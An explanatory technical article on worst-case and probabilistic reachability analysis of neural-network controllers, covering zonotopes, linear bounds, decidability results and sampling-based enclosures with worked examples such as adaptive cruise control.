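# Worst-case and probabilistic reachability analysis of neural-network controllers

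## What does reachability analysis ask of a neural-network controller?

Reachability analysis, a technique from control theory and formal verification, works out which states a moving system can get into. Engineers use it to show that an aircraft or a car stays out of danger and ends up where it should. Researchers have applied it to machines controlled by trained neural networks since about 2018, decades after the technique was developed. Engineers need it for these controllers because training produces a long list of numerical weights rather than a rule that they could read and check.

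### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. Its state is the list of numbers, such as positions, speeds and angles, that together with the next command determines what happens next. The controller, here a neural network, turns the current state into a command. The network is a stack of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

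Plant and controller together form a closed loop, since every command changes the state from which the network computes its next one. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the loop in two lines:

u(k) = N(x(k−1))

x(k) = P(x(k−1), u(k))

N is the network, P the plant, x the state and u the command. Combining the two lines gives a single function f that maps each state to the next, x(k) = f(x(k−1)).

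Feedback between the controller and the system it controls separates reachability analysis from the larger literature on verifying networks in isolation. That literature typically checks one decision, such as whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead avoids choosing "forward" despite any small sensor error. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a controller can be robust in this sense at every step and still violate safety, because errors compound over a long run.

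### Adaptive cruise control as an example

A car with adaptive cruise control follows another car, and the lead car suddenly brakes. Does the follower keep a safe distance for the next five seconds? Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, list this among the benchmarks of a yearly competition for verification tools. The state has six numbers: a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a for each car. Both cars obey

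x′ = v,  v′ = a,  a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where the prime means rate of change, c is the commanded acceleration and the last term is air drag. The lead car's command stays at −2. The follower's command comes from a network with five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are a set speed of 30, a desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the follower's own speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. It computes a new command every 0.1 seconds, so fifty commands cover the five seconds.

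The initial set, which contains the states from which the system may start, is a box in this problem. The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 with a speed of 32 to 32.2, and the follower starts between 10 and 11 with a speed of 30 to 30.2. Both have zero acceleration at the start. The horizon, the length of time the analysis covers, is 5 seconds. The unsafe set contains every state in which the gap is smaller than 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed, a threshold of about 52 at the start.

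Some problems also have a goal set that the system must reach. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a model car must get into a small region around the origin within 10 seconds. The car is also subject to a disturbance, which is an outside influence that the controller does not set. Here the disturbance is an error of up to 0.0001 in the car's acceleration, in either direction.

In the cruise-control case, the cars start at least 79 apart. If the follower held its speed, the gap after five seconds would be about 67, well above 52. If it instead kept accelerating at a rate of about 1, it would break the limit. A proof therefore has to rule out the network commanding roughly that acceleration for several seconds from anywhere in the box.

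### From single runs to whole sets

The obvious check is to pick a start, simulate the fifty commands and the motion between them, and see whether the gap stays large enough. This finds many faults, but the box contains infinitely many starts and each run tests only one. If the dangerous starts filled a millionth of the box, ten thousand random runs would have a 99 per cent chance of missing them all. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) therefore lists testing among the methods that cannot guarantee the absence of errors. Even a single run is only approximately right, because a computer follows the equations of motion in small steps and rounds as it goes. So when a simulation shows a violation in CORA, one of the competing tools, its developers use reachability analysis to recompute that run before they report it.

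Reachability analysis moves the whole box at once. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define the reachable set R(t), meaning all the states the closed loop can be in at time t, by a recursion:

R(0) = the initial set

R(t+1) = f(R(t))

Applying f to a set means applying it to every state in the set, combined with every disturbance the model allows, if there are any. The system is safe if R(t) shares no state with the unsafe set at any time up to the horizon. It reaches its goal if the final set lies entirely inside the goal set. In a continuous-time problem such as cruise control, the sets must also cover the times between steps.

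Computing R(t) exactly is rarely practical, so the tools compute an enclosure, a set that contains all of R(t) and usually more. If the enclosure does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does R(t), and this result covers all of the infinitely many initial states. A method that works this way is sound, meaning that it never declares a system safe when its model can reach an unsafe state. If the enclosure does overlap the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may or may not contain a reachable state.

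Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, have a small example in which it is all surplus. At each step a network receives two numbers, p and q, both between 0 and 1, and updates a running value z that starts at 0:

y₁ = ReLU(q − p)

y₂ = ReLU(p + q)

new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + old z)

z stays at 0 for all three steps, within its limit of 2, because p is never negative and y₂ is therefore always at least as large as y₁. An analysis that tracks only the range of each quantity cannot establish this, because it does not account for y₁ and y₂ coming from the same inputs. It finds y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, so it allows y₁ − y₂ to be as large as 1. Its upper bound on z then rises from 1 to 2 to 3, exceeding the limit.

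A tool therefore returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the enclosure met the specification. "Falsified" means the tool found a concrete run that violates the specification. "Unknown" means the tool established neither. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, labels the possible answers yes, no and unsure.

A single run that violates a specification is enough to falsify it. For one double-pendulum controller in the 2026 competition, the tool JuliaReach started a run from the corner of the initial box where every coordinate has its highest value, and the run violated the specification within eighteen control periods. An enclosure by itself can prove the system unsafe only if all of it lies inside the unsafe set.

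An "unknown" result often reflects the tool's limitations. CORA returned "unknown" for the pendulum's other controller, while JuliaReach and a third tool, CROWN-Reach, split the initial set into pieces and verified the same property. On cruise control, all four competing tools returned "verified" within 3.2 seconds, though one analysed a variant in which the network updates its command continuously.

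### Why exact answers are out of reach

An exact method would never return "unknown". Theorists have worked out how hard exact analysis is, and the difficulty varies considerably with the kind of network, the kind of plant and whether there is a time limit.

For a ReLU network alone, without the plant, deciding whether any allowed input produces an output in a given region is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Guy Katz and colleagues stated the result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired gaps in the proof. Their repair shows that the difficulty comes from determining which ReLUs pass their input through and which output zero. Once that pattern is fixed, the whole network is linear, and linear programming can solve the problem quickly. But n neurons have 2ⁿ such patterns,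 and a ReLU network with as many neurons as the cruise controller would have about 10³⁰ patterns. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

The NP-completeness result covers networks built from linear pieces. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, it was unclear whether an exact method exists. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proved this question equivalent to whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski raised that problem in the 1950s, and it was still open in 2023. *Verisig* (2018), an early work on closed loops, had shown that an exact method exists for sigmoid networks if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory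 is true. Allowing a small error in the output makes the problem NP-complete.

An exact method exists for the closed loop if the plant and the network both consist of linear pieces and the number of steps is fixed. Hosseini and colleagues prove this by writing all the steps as one system of constraints. The number of on-off choices grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the search through them can grow exponentially. A ReLU controller with 100 neurons, run for 50 steps, already involves 5,000 such choices, one per neuron per step.

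Without a time limit, no algorithm can tell for every control loop whether it reaches a given target set. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this by building a network that carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine at each turn of the loop. A two-counter machine is a simple computer with a line number and two counters that its program can raise, lower and test for zero. The loop reaches the line marked "stop" exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it halts. The proof works even though the plant only returns the network's output as the next state, there is a single starting state, and the weights are whole numbers. The network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. A single hidden layer is enough if its size and the number of inputs and outputs may grow with the program.

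This theorem concerns ReLU controllers that run for an unlimited number of steps, so it does not settle what happens over a fixed horizon. Even with no step limit, a search that looks one step further each time will eventually find the target set if the loop can reach it. This holds for a broad class of plants, including those that switch between several linear rules. If the loop cannot reach the target set, the search may run forever. The search can therefore confirm that a system is unsafe but cannot in general confirm that it is safe, which would be the more useful result.

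The cruise control problem has a time limit, but its plant is not piecewise linear because air drag grows with the square of the speed. For plants with nonlinear dynamics, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes the safety problem as undecidable even over a finite horizon, whatever the controller, and looks for a sound enclosure instead. "Undecidable" means that no single algorithm can solve every problem in the class, though a particular problem can still be easy, as cruise control evidently is.

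### Can it happen, and how likely is it?

This analysis is meant to determine whether the system can reach an unsafe state. The analyst needs to know only which starting states are possible and how large the disturbances can get. In Everett and colleagues' model, the noise can follow any distribution, as long as the analyst knows its upper and lower bounds.

Sometimes "yes, it can" is not much of an answer. Many serious failures, as Marzari and colleagues observe, come from low-probability events over long horizons, and worst-case methods either miss these or enclose far too much. One then wants to know how likely the failure is, and that takes an ingredient which the worst-case analysis never used: a probability distribution over the starts, the disturbances or both. For a loop without disturbances the failure probability is

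p = ∫_B ρ(x) dx

where B is the set of starts from which the loop enters the unsafe set within the horizon, and ρ is the density, a function that says how much probability lies around each state. (Carrying a density forward to later times is a separate problem.)

The choice of ρ can change p a great deal. Suppose, contrary to what the tools found, that the cruise controller failed exactly when the lead car started between 90 and 91. If all positions from 90 to 110 are equally likely, p is 5 per cent. If the positions follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 3, p is about 0.1 per cent. The car, the network and the initial box are the same in both cases, and failure is possible in both.

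A "verified" verdict settles both questions for the model, because p is then zero for every distribution that stays within the initial set and the disturbance limits. A "falsified" verdict barely constrains p. If the starting state has a probability density, the single failing start that the tool found has probability zero, so p depends on how much probability lies on the other starts that fail.

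## How do zonotopes and linear bounds enclose every reachable state?

At each control step, worst-case tools propagate a set of states through the network to get a set of commands, and then through the plant to get the next set of states. The tools differ in the shapes they use to enclose these sets and in how well those shapes preserve the link between each state and its command.

A loop with one state and one neuron is enough to show the difference. Let the state x start anywhere in [−1, 1], let the network be u = −ReLU(x), and let the plant add the command to the state:

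next x = x + u = x − ReLU(x)

A negative state stays put and a positive state goes to zero, so the exact reachable set after one step is [−1, 0]. An analysis that tracks only ranges bounds u by [−1, 0], adds that to [−1, 1] and gets [−2, 1], which is three times as long as the exact set. The state could reach −2 only if x = −1 and u = −1 at the same time, but the network outputs −1 only when x = 1.

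### Boxes, polytopes and zonotopes

A box stores a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate but not how the coordinates depend on each other. If the plant rotates a square by 45 degrees, the smallest box around the result has twice the area of the square. A polytope is a bounded region with flat faces, defined by a list of linear inequalities. It can represent any linear relation between coordinates, but the sum of two polytopes can have far more faces than the two have in total, and the analysis has to add sets at every step.

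Zonotopes are a compromise between the two. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, define one by a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to g_h, which the literature calls generators:

Z = { c + ε₁g₁ + … + ε_h g_h, with each εᵢ in [−1, 1] }

In the plane, a zonotope built from two vectors is a parallelogram, and adding a third vector usually makes it a hexagon. A box is a zonotope whose vectors point along the axes. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so a triangle is not a zonotope.

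Linear maps and sums need no rounding up. For a matrix M and a constant b,

M(c + Σ εᵢgᵢ) + b = (Mc + b) + Σ εᵢ(Mgᵢ)

so the tool multiplies the centre and each vector by M and is done. To add two independent zonotopes, it adds the centres and joins the two lists of vectors. The range of any coordinate is also quick to find: the centre's entry, plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the vectors' entries.

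| Operation | Box | Zonotope | Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | rounds up | exact | exact |
| Sum of two sets | exact | exact | exact, but can be expensive |
| Cut along a linear inequality | exact only if the cut follows an axis | rounds up | exact |

Boxes, zonotopes and polytopes cannot represent a disc exactly. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that a disc has a tightest enclosing box but no tightest enclosing zonotope or polytope, because adding faces can always improve the fit.

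The initial box of the cruise control problem needs only four vectors, since both accelerations start at exactly zero. The lead car's position is 100 + 10ε₁ and its speed 32.1 + 0.1ε₂. The follower's position is 10.5 + 0.5ε₃ and its speed 30.1 + 0.1ε₄. The network's changing inputs are linear combinations of these numbers:

gap = 89.5 + 10ε₁ − 0.5ε₃

relative speed = 2 + 0.1ε₂ − 0.1ε₄

follower's speed = 30.1 + 0.1ε₄

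The weight ε₄ has opposite signs in two of the inputs, which encodes that a faster follower has a lower relative speed. Three separate ranges would lose this relationship.

Whether a proof succeeds can depend on tracking the weights that variables share. In an example from the textbook, x = 2 + ε₁ and y = 4 + ε₁ + ε₂, where each ε lies in [−1, 1]. The ranges of x and y are [1, 3] and [2, 6], which overlap, so a box cannot prove that y is always larger than x. Subtracting the expressions cancels ε₁ and gives y − x = 2 + ε₂, which is at least 1.

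### Carrying the set through a ReLU

Each layer's weights and constants form a linear map, so the tool can pass the zonotope through them exactly. The nonlinear function that follows is harder to handle. The tool first computes the range [l, u] of each neuron's input. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns its input unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it returns zero. The tool handles both cases exactly, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) calls such neurons stable. A neuron is undecided if l is below 0 and u is above 0.

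The graph of the ReLU over [l, u] is a bent line, and the tool has to enclose it in a band between two parallel lines, because a zonotope cannot bend. The upper line joins the ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Its slope is

λ = u / (u − l)

and its equation is y = λ(x − l) = λx − ul/(u − l). The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. It stays below the graph because λ lies between 0 and 1: for positive x, λx is at most x, and for negative x, λx is below zero. With

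μ = −ul / (2(u − l))

the band runs from λx to λx + 2μ. Its centre line is λx + μ, and its edges are μ above and μ below that line:

y = λx + μ ± μ

To write this as a zonotope, the tool replaces "± μ" with μ times a new weight between −1 and 1. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) takes this form from earlier work on isolated networks. Any other slope would make the band taller.

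For l = −1 and u = 1, λ is 1/2 and μ is 1/4, so

y = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂

Here the zonotope gives y a range of [−0.5, 1], although the true range is [0, 1]. A third of the computed range is impossible because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Range analysis of this neuron alone gives exactly [0, 1]. The zonotope's range is looser, but the zonotope also records how y rises with x, and the plant step needs that relation.

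The tightest convex shape around the bent line is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which has half the area of the zonotope's band. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) links the two shapes through an early linear-programming method by Kolter and Wong. That method started from the triangle but initially bounded it from below by a line parallel to its top edge, which reproduces the zonotope bounds exactly.

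The same method works for smooth neurons. For a sigmoid, which rises gradually from 0 to 1, both lines have the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends of [l, u], and each line passes through a different end of the curve. On [−1, 1], the band between them is only about 0.07 high, compared with 0.5 for the ReLU, and it gives the exact range of y.

### Putting the command into the plant

In the one-neuron loop, the state is x = ε₁ and the command is minus the expression for y. Adding them gives

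next x = ε₁ − (0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂) = −0.25 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.25ε₂

which ranges over [−1, 0.5]. Half of ε₁ has cancelled, because the analysis still treats the ε₁ in the command as the ε₁ in the state. The surplus at the top, from 0 to 0.5, comes from the ReLU band.

If the tool instead computed the set of commands, [−1, 0.5], and added it to the set of states as if the two were independent, the result would be [−2, 1.5], which is worse than plain range analysis. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, warn against this shortcut and show how to avoid it for a linear plant, next x = Ax + Bu. Where the state's vector gᵢ and the command's vector kᵢ share a weight, the new vector is Agᵢ + Bkᵢ. A vector kⱼ that arose inside the network shares no weight with a state vector, so it becomes Bkⱼ.

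In a continuous-time plant such as the cars, the command stays constant for a whole control period while the state moves. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore treat the command as an extra state whose rate of change is zero. They combine states and commands into one joint set with common weights, propagate it through the plant's equations for one period, and then drop the command coordinates. They compute one set for the end of the period and another for the time during it.

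A nonlinear plant needs a further relaxation, which means replacing the nonlinear function by simpler bounds over a region, as the band does for the ReLU. In the scheme that Krsmanović and colleagues outline, the tool linearises the plant around a point in the current set, applies the resulting linear map, and adds a set large enough to cover the linearisation error. The air drag on the follower shows how large that error is. With a speed of 30.1 + 0.1ε₄,

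v² = 906.01 + 6.02ε₄ + 0.01ε₄²

The square of ε₄ lies between 0 and 1, so the last term lies between 0 and 0.01, and the tool can replace it with 0.005 ± 0.005. The equation of motion multiplies v² by 0.0001, which reduces the error to ±0.0000005, so drag adds very little error at the start of this problem. If the range of speeds were a hundred times as wide, the error would be ten thousand times as large.

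### Pruning the vectors

Each undecided ReLU, error set or disturbance set adds a vector to the zonotope. The zonotope starts with four vectors, and the cruise controller has 100 neurons, so each of its fifty commands can add up to 100 more. Without pruning vectors, each step would take longer to compute than the one before.

Order reduction replaces a zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer vectors. In the simplest version, the tool keeps most of the vectors and puts a box around the rest. For example, if the rest are (0.3, 0.1), (0.1, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.1), their absolute entries add up to 0.5 and 0.4, so the tool replaces them with (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.4). Alternatively, the tool can choose as many of the kept vectors as the state has dimensions, express each remaining vector as a combination of them, and lengthen the chosen vectors to compensate.

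Boxing preserves the range of each coordinate but discards the dependence between coordinates, which can loosen the bounds after the next linear map. For example, the vector (0.1, −0.1) contributes nothing to the sum of the two coordinates because its entries cancel. Boxing replaces it with (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), which have independent weights, so the sum can vary by 0.2 in either direction.

Krsmanović and colleagues therefore decide separately for each vector whether to box or absorb it, using the plant's next linear map to estimate which operation will enlarge the set less. Their enclosures were tighter than those of the best single method on almost all of eleven nonlinear test problems, and took about 10 per cent more computing time on average. The exceptions were problems where the predicted map was inaccurate. A bad prediction makes the set looser, but it still contains every reachable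 state because both operations only enlarge it.

### Bounding the command by linear functions of the state

Linear bounds are a second way to preserve the link between state and command. The analyst looks for two linear functions that hold the network's output between them:

Φx + β ≤ N(x) ≤ Ψx + α for every x in the current region

CROWN, a 2018 method for networks in isolation, computes the matrices Φ and Ψ and the constants β and α from the network's weights. It first bounds each neuron with an upper and a lower line. For an undecided ReLU, the upper line joins the ends of the graph, and the lower line can be any line through the origin with slope between 0 and 1. The method then works backwards from the output. For the upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line where the neuron's weight is positive and with its lower line where the weight is negative. Repeating this layer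 by layer gives an expression that depends only on the network's inputs.

This is enough to verify the running-value network of Hosseini and colleagues, on which range analysis failed. There, y₁ = ReLU(q − p) and y₂ = ReLU(p + q), with p and q between 0 and 1. The first neuron's input lies in [−1, 1], so its upper line is (q − p + 1)/2. The second neuron's input is never negative, so y₂ is exactly p + q. Therefore

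y₁ − y₂ ≤ (q − p + 1)/2 − (p + q) = 0.5 − 1.5p − 0.5q ≤ 0.5

The upper bound on the running value is now 1.5 after three steps, below the limit of 2. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) note in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that range analysis is the special case of CROWN in which every line is flat. They also note that the bounds tighten as the region shrinks, which is why many tools split the region.

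Everett and colleagues insert these functions into the plant before computing any range. Take a linear plant, next x = Ax + Bu + c, and look for the largest possible value of its i-th coordinate. For each command uⱼ, they check the sign of the entry Bᵢⱼ. If it is positive, a larger command raises the coordinate, so they substitute the upper function. If it is negative, they substitute the lower one. Either way, the command disappears and a linear function of the current state remains:

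next xᵢ ≤ mx + n

Here m is a row of coefficients and n is a constant, into which they also put the worst values of any bounded noise. The last task is to maximise mx + n over the current set. For a polytope, this is a linear program. For a box with centre x̊ and half-widths r, the answer is a formula:

largest value = mx̊ + |m₁|r₁ + |m₂|r₂ + … + n

The smallest value follows in the same way, with the roles of the two functions reversed. The limits for all coordinates together form the next box. To get a polytope instead, they bound other linear combinations of the coordinates, one for each face.

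On the one-neuron loop, the upper line gives u ≥ −(x + 1)/2, so the next x is at least (x − 1)/2, which is never below −1. A lower line with slope s gives u ≤ −sx, so the next x is at most (1 − s)x, which is never above 1 − s. With s = 1 the enclosure is [−1, 0], which is exact, and with s = 0 it is [−1, 1]. With s = 1/2, the slope a zonotope has to use, it is [−1, 0.5] again. Linear bounds have an advantage over zonotopes because they allow s to be chosen freely, and newer versions of CROWN use gradient descent to find good slopes.

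Everett and colleagues measured what is lost without the substitution. Their plant was a double integrator, a point on a line with a command that changes its position and speed once per second. They trained the network on 2,420 examples from a conventional controller. The table gives the running time and the over-approximation error, which measures how much larger the computed sets are than the true reachable sets. Reach-LP is their own method, and CL-CROWN is a variant that uses the same CROWN bounds but computes the range of the commands first.

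| Method | Network and plant | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | analysed separately | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Reach-LP | analysed together | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-SDP | analysed together | 42.57 s | 207 |

Analysing the two together cut the error by a factor of about 400 and took no extra time. The reduction is so large because any excess in one step's enclosure carries over into the next.

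Reach-SDP, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, describes the neurons by quadratic constraints instead of lines. For a ReLU, the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0 hold exactly when y = ReLU(x). Optimising under such constraints directly is hard, so a semidefinite relaxation treats each product of two variables as a new unknown. It puts these unknowns in a matrix and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite. This condition is convex, and any matrix of actual products satisfies it. The matrix can relate different neurons to each other, whereas CROWN's lines bound one neuron at a time. The matrix's size also grows with the square of the number of variables, which helps explain why Reach-SDP was about 2,500 times slower than Reach-LP. Everett and colleagues also use a semidefinite relaxation for plants with polynomial terms, where maximising over the current set is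 no longer a linear program.

For nonlinear plants in continuous time, Jafarpour and colleagues combine CROWN with a different plant step. They build a system with twice as many states, half for the lower corner of a box and half for the upper corner, and choose its equations so that the box always encloses every trajectory of the original loop. Simulating this system once gives a box for every moment up to the horizon. This is very fast, but because each set is a box, it can include states the loop cannot reach.

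### Sets with corners, branches and curves

An ordinary zonotope is symmetric, so it cannot represent the triangle around an undecided ReLU. A constrained zonotope can, because it adds linear equations that the weights on its generators must satisfy, and these equations cut pieces off the symmetric shape. Any bounded convex polytope can be written as a constrained zonotope, and intersections can be computed exactly. On the one-neuron loop, the triangle's edge y ≥ x gives x − y ≤ 0, and the enclosure is again exactly [−1, 0].

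Zhang and Xu's construction adds four variables and three equations for every undecided neuron, where an ordinary zonotope needs one new vector. The equations rule out some combinations of weights, so the tool has to solve a linear program to find a range instead of adding absolute values. Pruning is also harder because, as *Ellipsotopes* (2021) notes in proposing a related family of shapes, the equations need their own reduction strategies.

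Even the triangle encloses points that the network can never produce, since the true graph is only the bent line along two of its edges. A tool can avoid these extra points by splitting the set at x = 0 and following each half separately, but the number of pieces can double with every undecided neuron. A hybrid zonotope represents all the pieces as one object. Besides the ordinary weights, it has binary weights, each either −1 or 1, and each choice of the binary weights selects one convex piece, which may be empty. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) uses this representation to compute the exact reachable sets of a linear plant with a ReLU controller, including sets that are not convex.

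The exponential growth remains, but it is now in the number of binary weights. In their algorithm, each undecided neuron doubles that number and adds one, so ten such neurons turn an ordinary zonotope into a set with 1,023 binary weights. To check whether the set touches an unsafe region, the tool solves a mixed-integer linear program, a search over binary choices that can take exponential time. The two researchers also give heuristics for shrinking the representation, but the resulting set is no longer exact.

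Polynomial zonotopes bend the set instead of branching it. Their vectors can have products and powers of the weights as factors, such as ε₁² or ε₁³ε₂. The two coordinates (ε₁, ε₁²), for example, trace an arc of a parabola that no ordinary zonotope could represent. Kochdumper and colleagues use this to replace the straight band around a ReLU by a curved one. For l = −1 and u = 1, their quadratic is

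g(x) = 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25

The ReLU is never above g(x) and at most 0.25 below it, so the curved band is half as high as the straight one. On the one-neuron loop, the curved band gives the set [−1, 0.25], halfway between the exact set and the zonotope's.

Exact bounds on a polynomial zonotope take too long to compute for every neuron, so Kochdumper and colleagues use a quick estimate that bounds each term separately. In this example, the estimate treats x and x² as unrelated and gives [−1, 0.5], the same range as before. The curved shape therefore helps only as long as the tool passes on the shape itself, not just its estimated range. Squaring also adds terms, so one quadratic layer turns ten terms into 65 before the tool merges duplicates. In one experiment, the team used quadratics for the first two layers and straight bands for the rest.

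Taylor models, an older representation, can also represent curved sets. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial uncertainties plus an interval that covers what the polynomial leaves out. For the drag term above, a first-order model keeps 906.01 + 6.02ε₄ and puts the rest into the interval [0, 0.01]. A second-order model also keeps the ε₄² term and has no remainder. Higher orders follow a nonlinear plant more closely but need more terms. Taylor expansion also requires derivatives, which exist everywhere in a sigmoid network but not at the corner of a ReLU. In Kochdumper and colleagues' comparison on random networks, Taylor models captured some of the curvature but were less precise than polynomial zonotopes. They attribute this partly to the interval remainder, which grows quickly, while a polynomial zonotope covers the same errors with a zonotope.

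Because the network and the plant pose different problems, some tools use a different representation for each. According to Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach carries zonotopes through the network and Taylor models through the plant, and CROWN-Reach pairs Taylor models with CROWN's linear bounds. Passing from one representation to the other can lose the precision gained by using both. JuliaReach encloses its Taylor model in a zonotope before the network step, which Kochdumper and colleagues identify as a point where it loses dependencies. CROWN-Reach substitutes the linear bounds symbolically into the Taylor model, so the command remains a function of the same uncertainties as the state.

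## What do Lipschitz constants and convex hulls of simulations guarantee?

Tools that use zonotopes or linear bounds must work through the network neuron by neuron. A second family of methods simulates the closed loop from many starting states, then uses a bound on how fast neighbouring runs can drift apart to account for the starting states in between.

### The hull of the simulated states

The simplest version simulates the system from random starting states and takes the convex hull of the end states, which is the smallest convex set containing them all. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, treat this hull as a random set because it depends on which starting states are drawn. They prove that it converges to the convex hull of the true reachable set as the number of samples grows, provided every part of the reachable set has some chance of receiving a sample.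 The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

With finitely many samples, the hull can be too small. In the one-neuron loop, where x starts in [−1, 1], the exact reachable set is [−1, 0]. With 100 random starts, the lowest end state is about −0.98 on average. If every state below −0.99 were unsafe, the hull would usually miss the unsafe states. Lew and Pavone point out that when the reachable set is convex, the hull is always a subset of it. They also found that, for a learned model with four state variables, the hull's share of the true volume fell over the ten steps they simulated.

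The hull can also be too large, because it fills in holes and curved gaps that no trajectory enters. If the reachable states form the arc (ε, ε²) with ε between −1 and 1, the hull of many samples contains points close to (0, 1), which is 0.87 away from the nearest reachable state. In *Learning Density Distribution of Reachable States for Autonomous Systems*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2021) found systems in which over 90 per cent of the states lay in less than a tenth of the hull's volume.

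A bare hull therefore cannot verify safety, and its overlap with the unsafe set proves a violation only if one of the simulated states is itself unsafe. The hull can still be useful for planning. Lew and Pavone planned a path for a simulated spacecraft with 13 state variables in 875 milliseconds, using 100 samples and one gradient step that pushed the samples outwards. They say they cannot guarantee the path's safety for every possible mass and inertia.

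### How much padding makes the hull sound

To turn samples into an enclosure, the analyst needs a Lipschitz constant, which is a bound on how much a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If f is one step of the loop and L is its Lipschitz constant, then

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|

for any two states x and y in the region of interest. Applying this T times shows that two runs that start a distance r apart are at most L^T·r apart after T steps. So if every initial state lies within r of a sample, every reachable state after T steps lies within L^T·r of a simulated one. Padding the hull by that distance in every direction gives a sound enclosure, although the holes stay filled. A union of balls around the simulated states is also sound and leaves the larger holes open.

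The number of samples can be enormous. If L = 1.1 and T = 50, L^T is about 117, so a padding of 0.1 requires r to be at most 0.1/117, or about 0.00085. If the initial set is a four-dimensional unit cube and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, each sample covers a cube with sides of 2r, or about 0.0017. Covering the unit cube takes 587 samples along each side and 587⁴ in total, which is about 10¹¹. At a million simulations per second, this would take 33 hours. With six state variables instead of four, it would take about 1,300 years.

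A shorter horizon or a smaller Lipschitz constant requires far fewer samples. With L = 1.1 and ten steps, 28,561 samples are enough. With L = 1, nearby runs never move farther apart, so 625 samples are enough for any horizon.

### Random samples and a confidence level

The calculation above places the samples on a grid. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021) derive guarantees for random samples in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*. In their result, L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole map from the initial state to the end state, so it already includes the growth over all the steps. They also assume that every point on the boundary of the reachable set is reached from the boundary of the initial set, so it is enough to sample the initial set's boundary.

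Their argument covers the boundary with D small balls of radius ε/(2L). If some sample lies within ε/(2L) of each ball's centre, then every boundary state is within ε/L of a sample, and its end state is within ε of a simulated one. Suppose each sample has at least a probability Λ of landing that close to any given centre. The probability that M samples all miss one centre is at most (1 − Λ)^M, so the probability that they miss at least one of the D centres is at most

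δ = D (1 − Λ)^M

With a confidence of at least 1 − δ, the hull padded by ε contains every reachable state. Confidence here is the probability, over the random draw of samples, that the padded hull contains them all.

They applied this to a double integrator with a small ReLU controller. The initial set was a square with sides of 0.5, so its boundary has length 2. For ε = 0.02 and L = 1, D is at most 101 and Λ is 0.01, and 1,376 samples give a confidence of 99.99 per cent. In their experiments with 1,000 samples, the padded hull was tighter than Reach-LP's sets. Reach-LP's excess grew over the nine steps even when it split the initial set into 16 pieces.

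Random sampling is inefficient in this example. Under the same assumptions, 50 evenly spaced boundary points would put every boundary state within 0.02 of a sample, which would guarantee that the padded hull is an enclosure.

The weakest assumption is L = 1, which Lew and colleagues chose because the controller stabilises the loop; they did not compute it. Distances between states can still grow in a stable loop. The linear rule that sends (x, y) to (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y) eventually brings every state to the origin, but its first step roughly doubles the distance between (0, 0) and (0, 1). If L were 10 in the double-integrator example, the same guarantee would require about 16,000 samples. The boundary assumption can also fail. For example, x² maps [−1, 1] to [0, 1], but both endpoints map to 1, and 0 comes from the middle of the interval. Sampling the whole initial set avoids this problem but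 takes more samples.

Smoothness reduces the number of samples considerably. Suppose every boundary state lies within a distance s of a sample. The basic argument bounds the hull's error by Ls. Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, prove the bound

½ (L/r + H) s²

where r is the radius of a ball that can roll along the boundary of the initial set, both inside and outside, and H is a Lipschitz constant of the map's derivative. For a unit disc that the map leaves unchanged, L and r are 1 and H is 0. With s = 0.1, the basic bound is 0.1 and the new one is 0.005, which is almost exactly the gap between a circle and the chord joining neighbouring samples.

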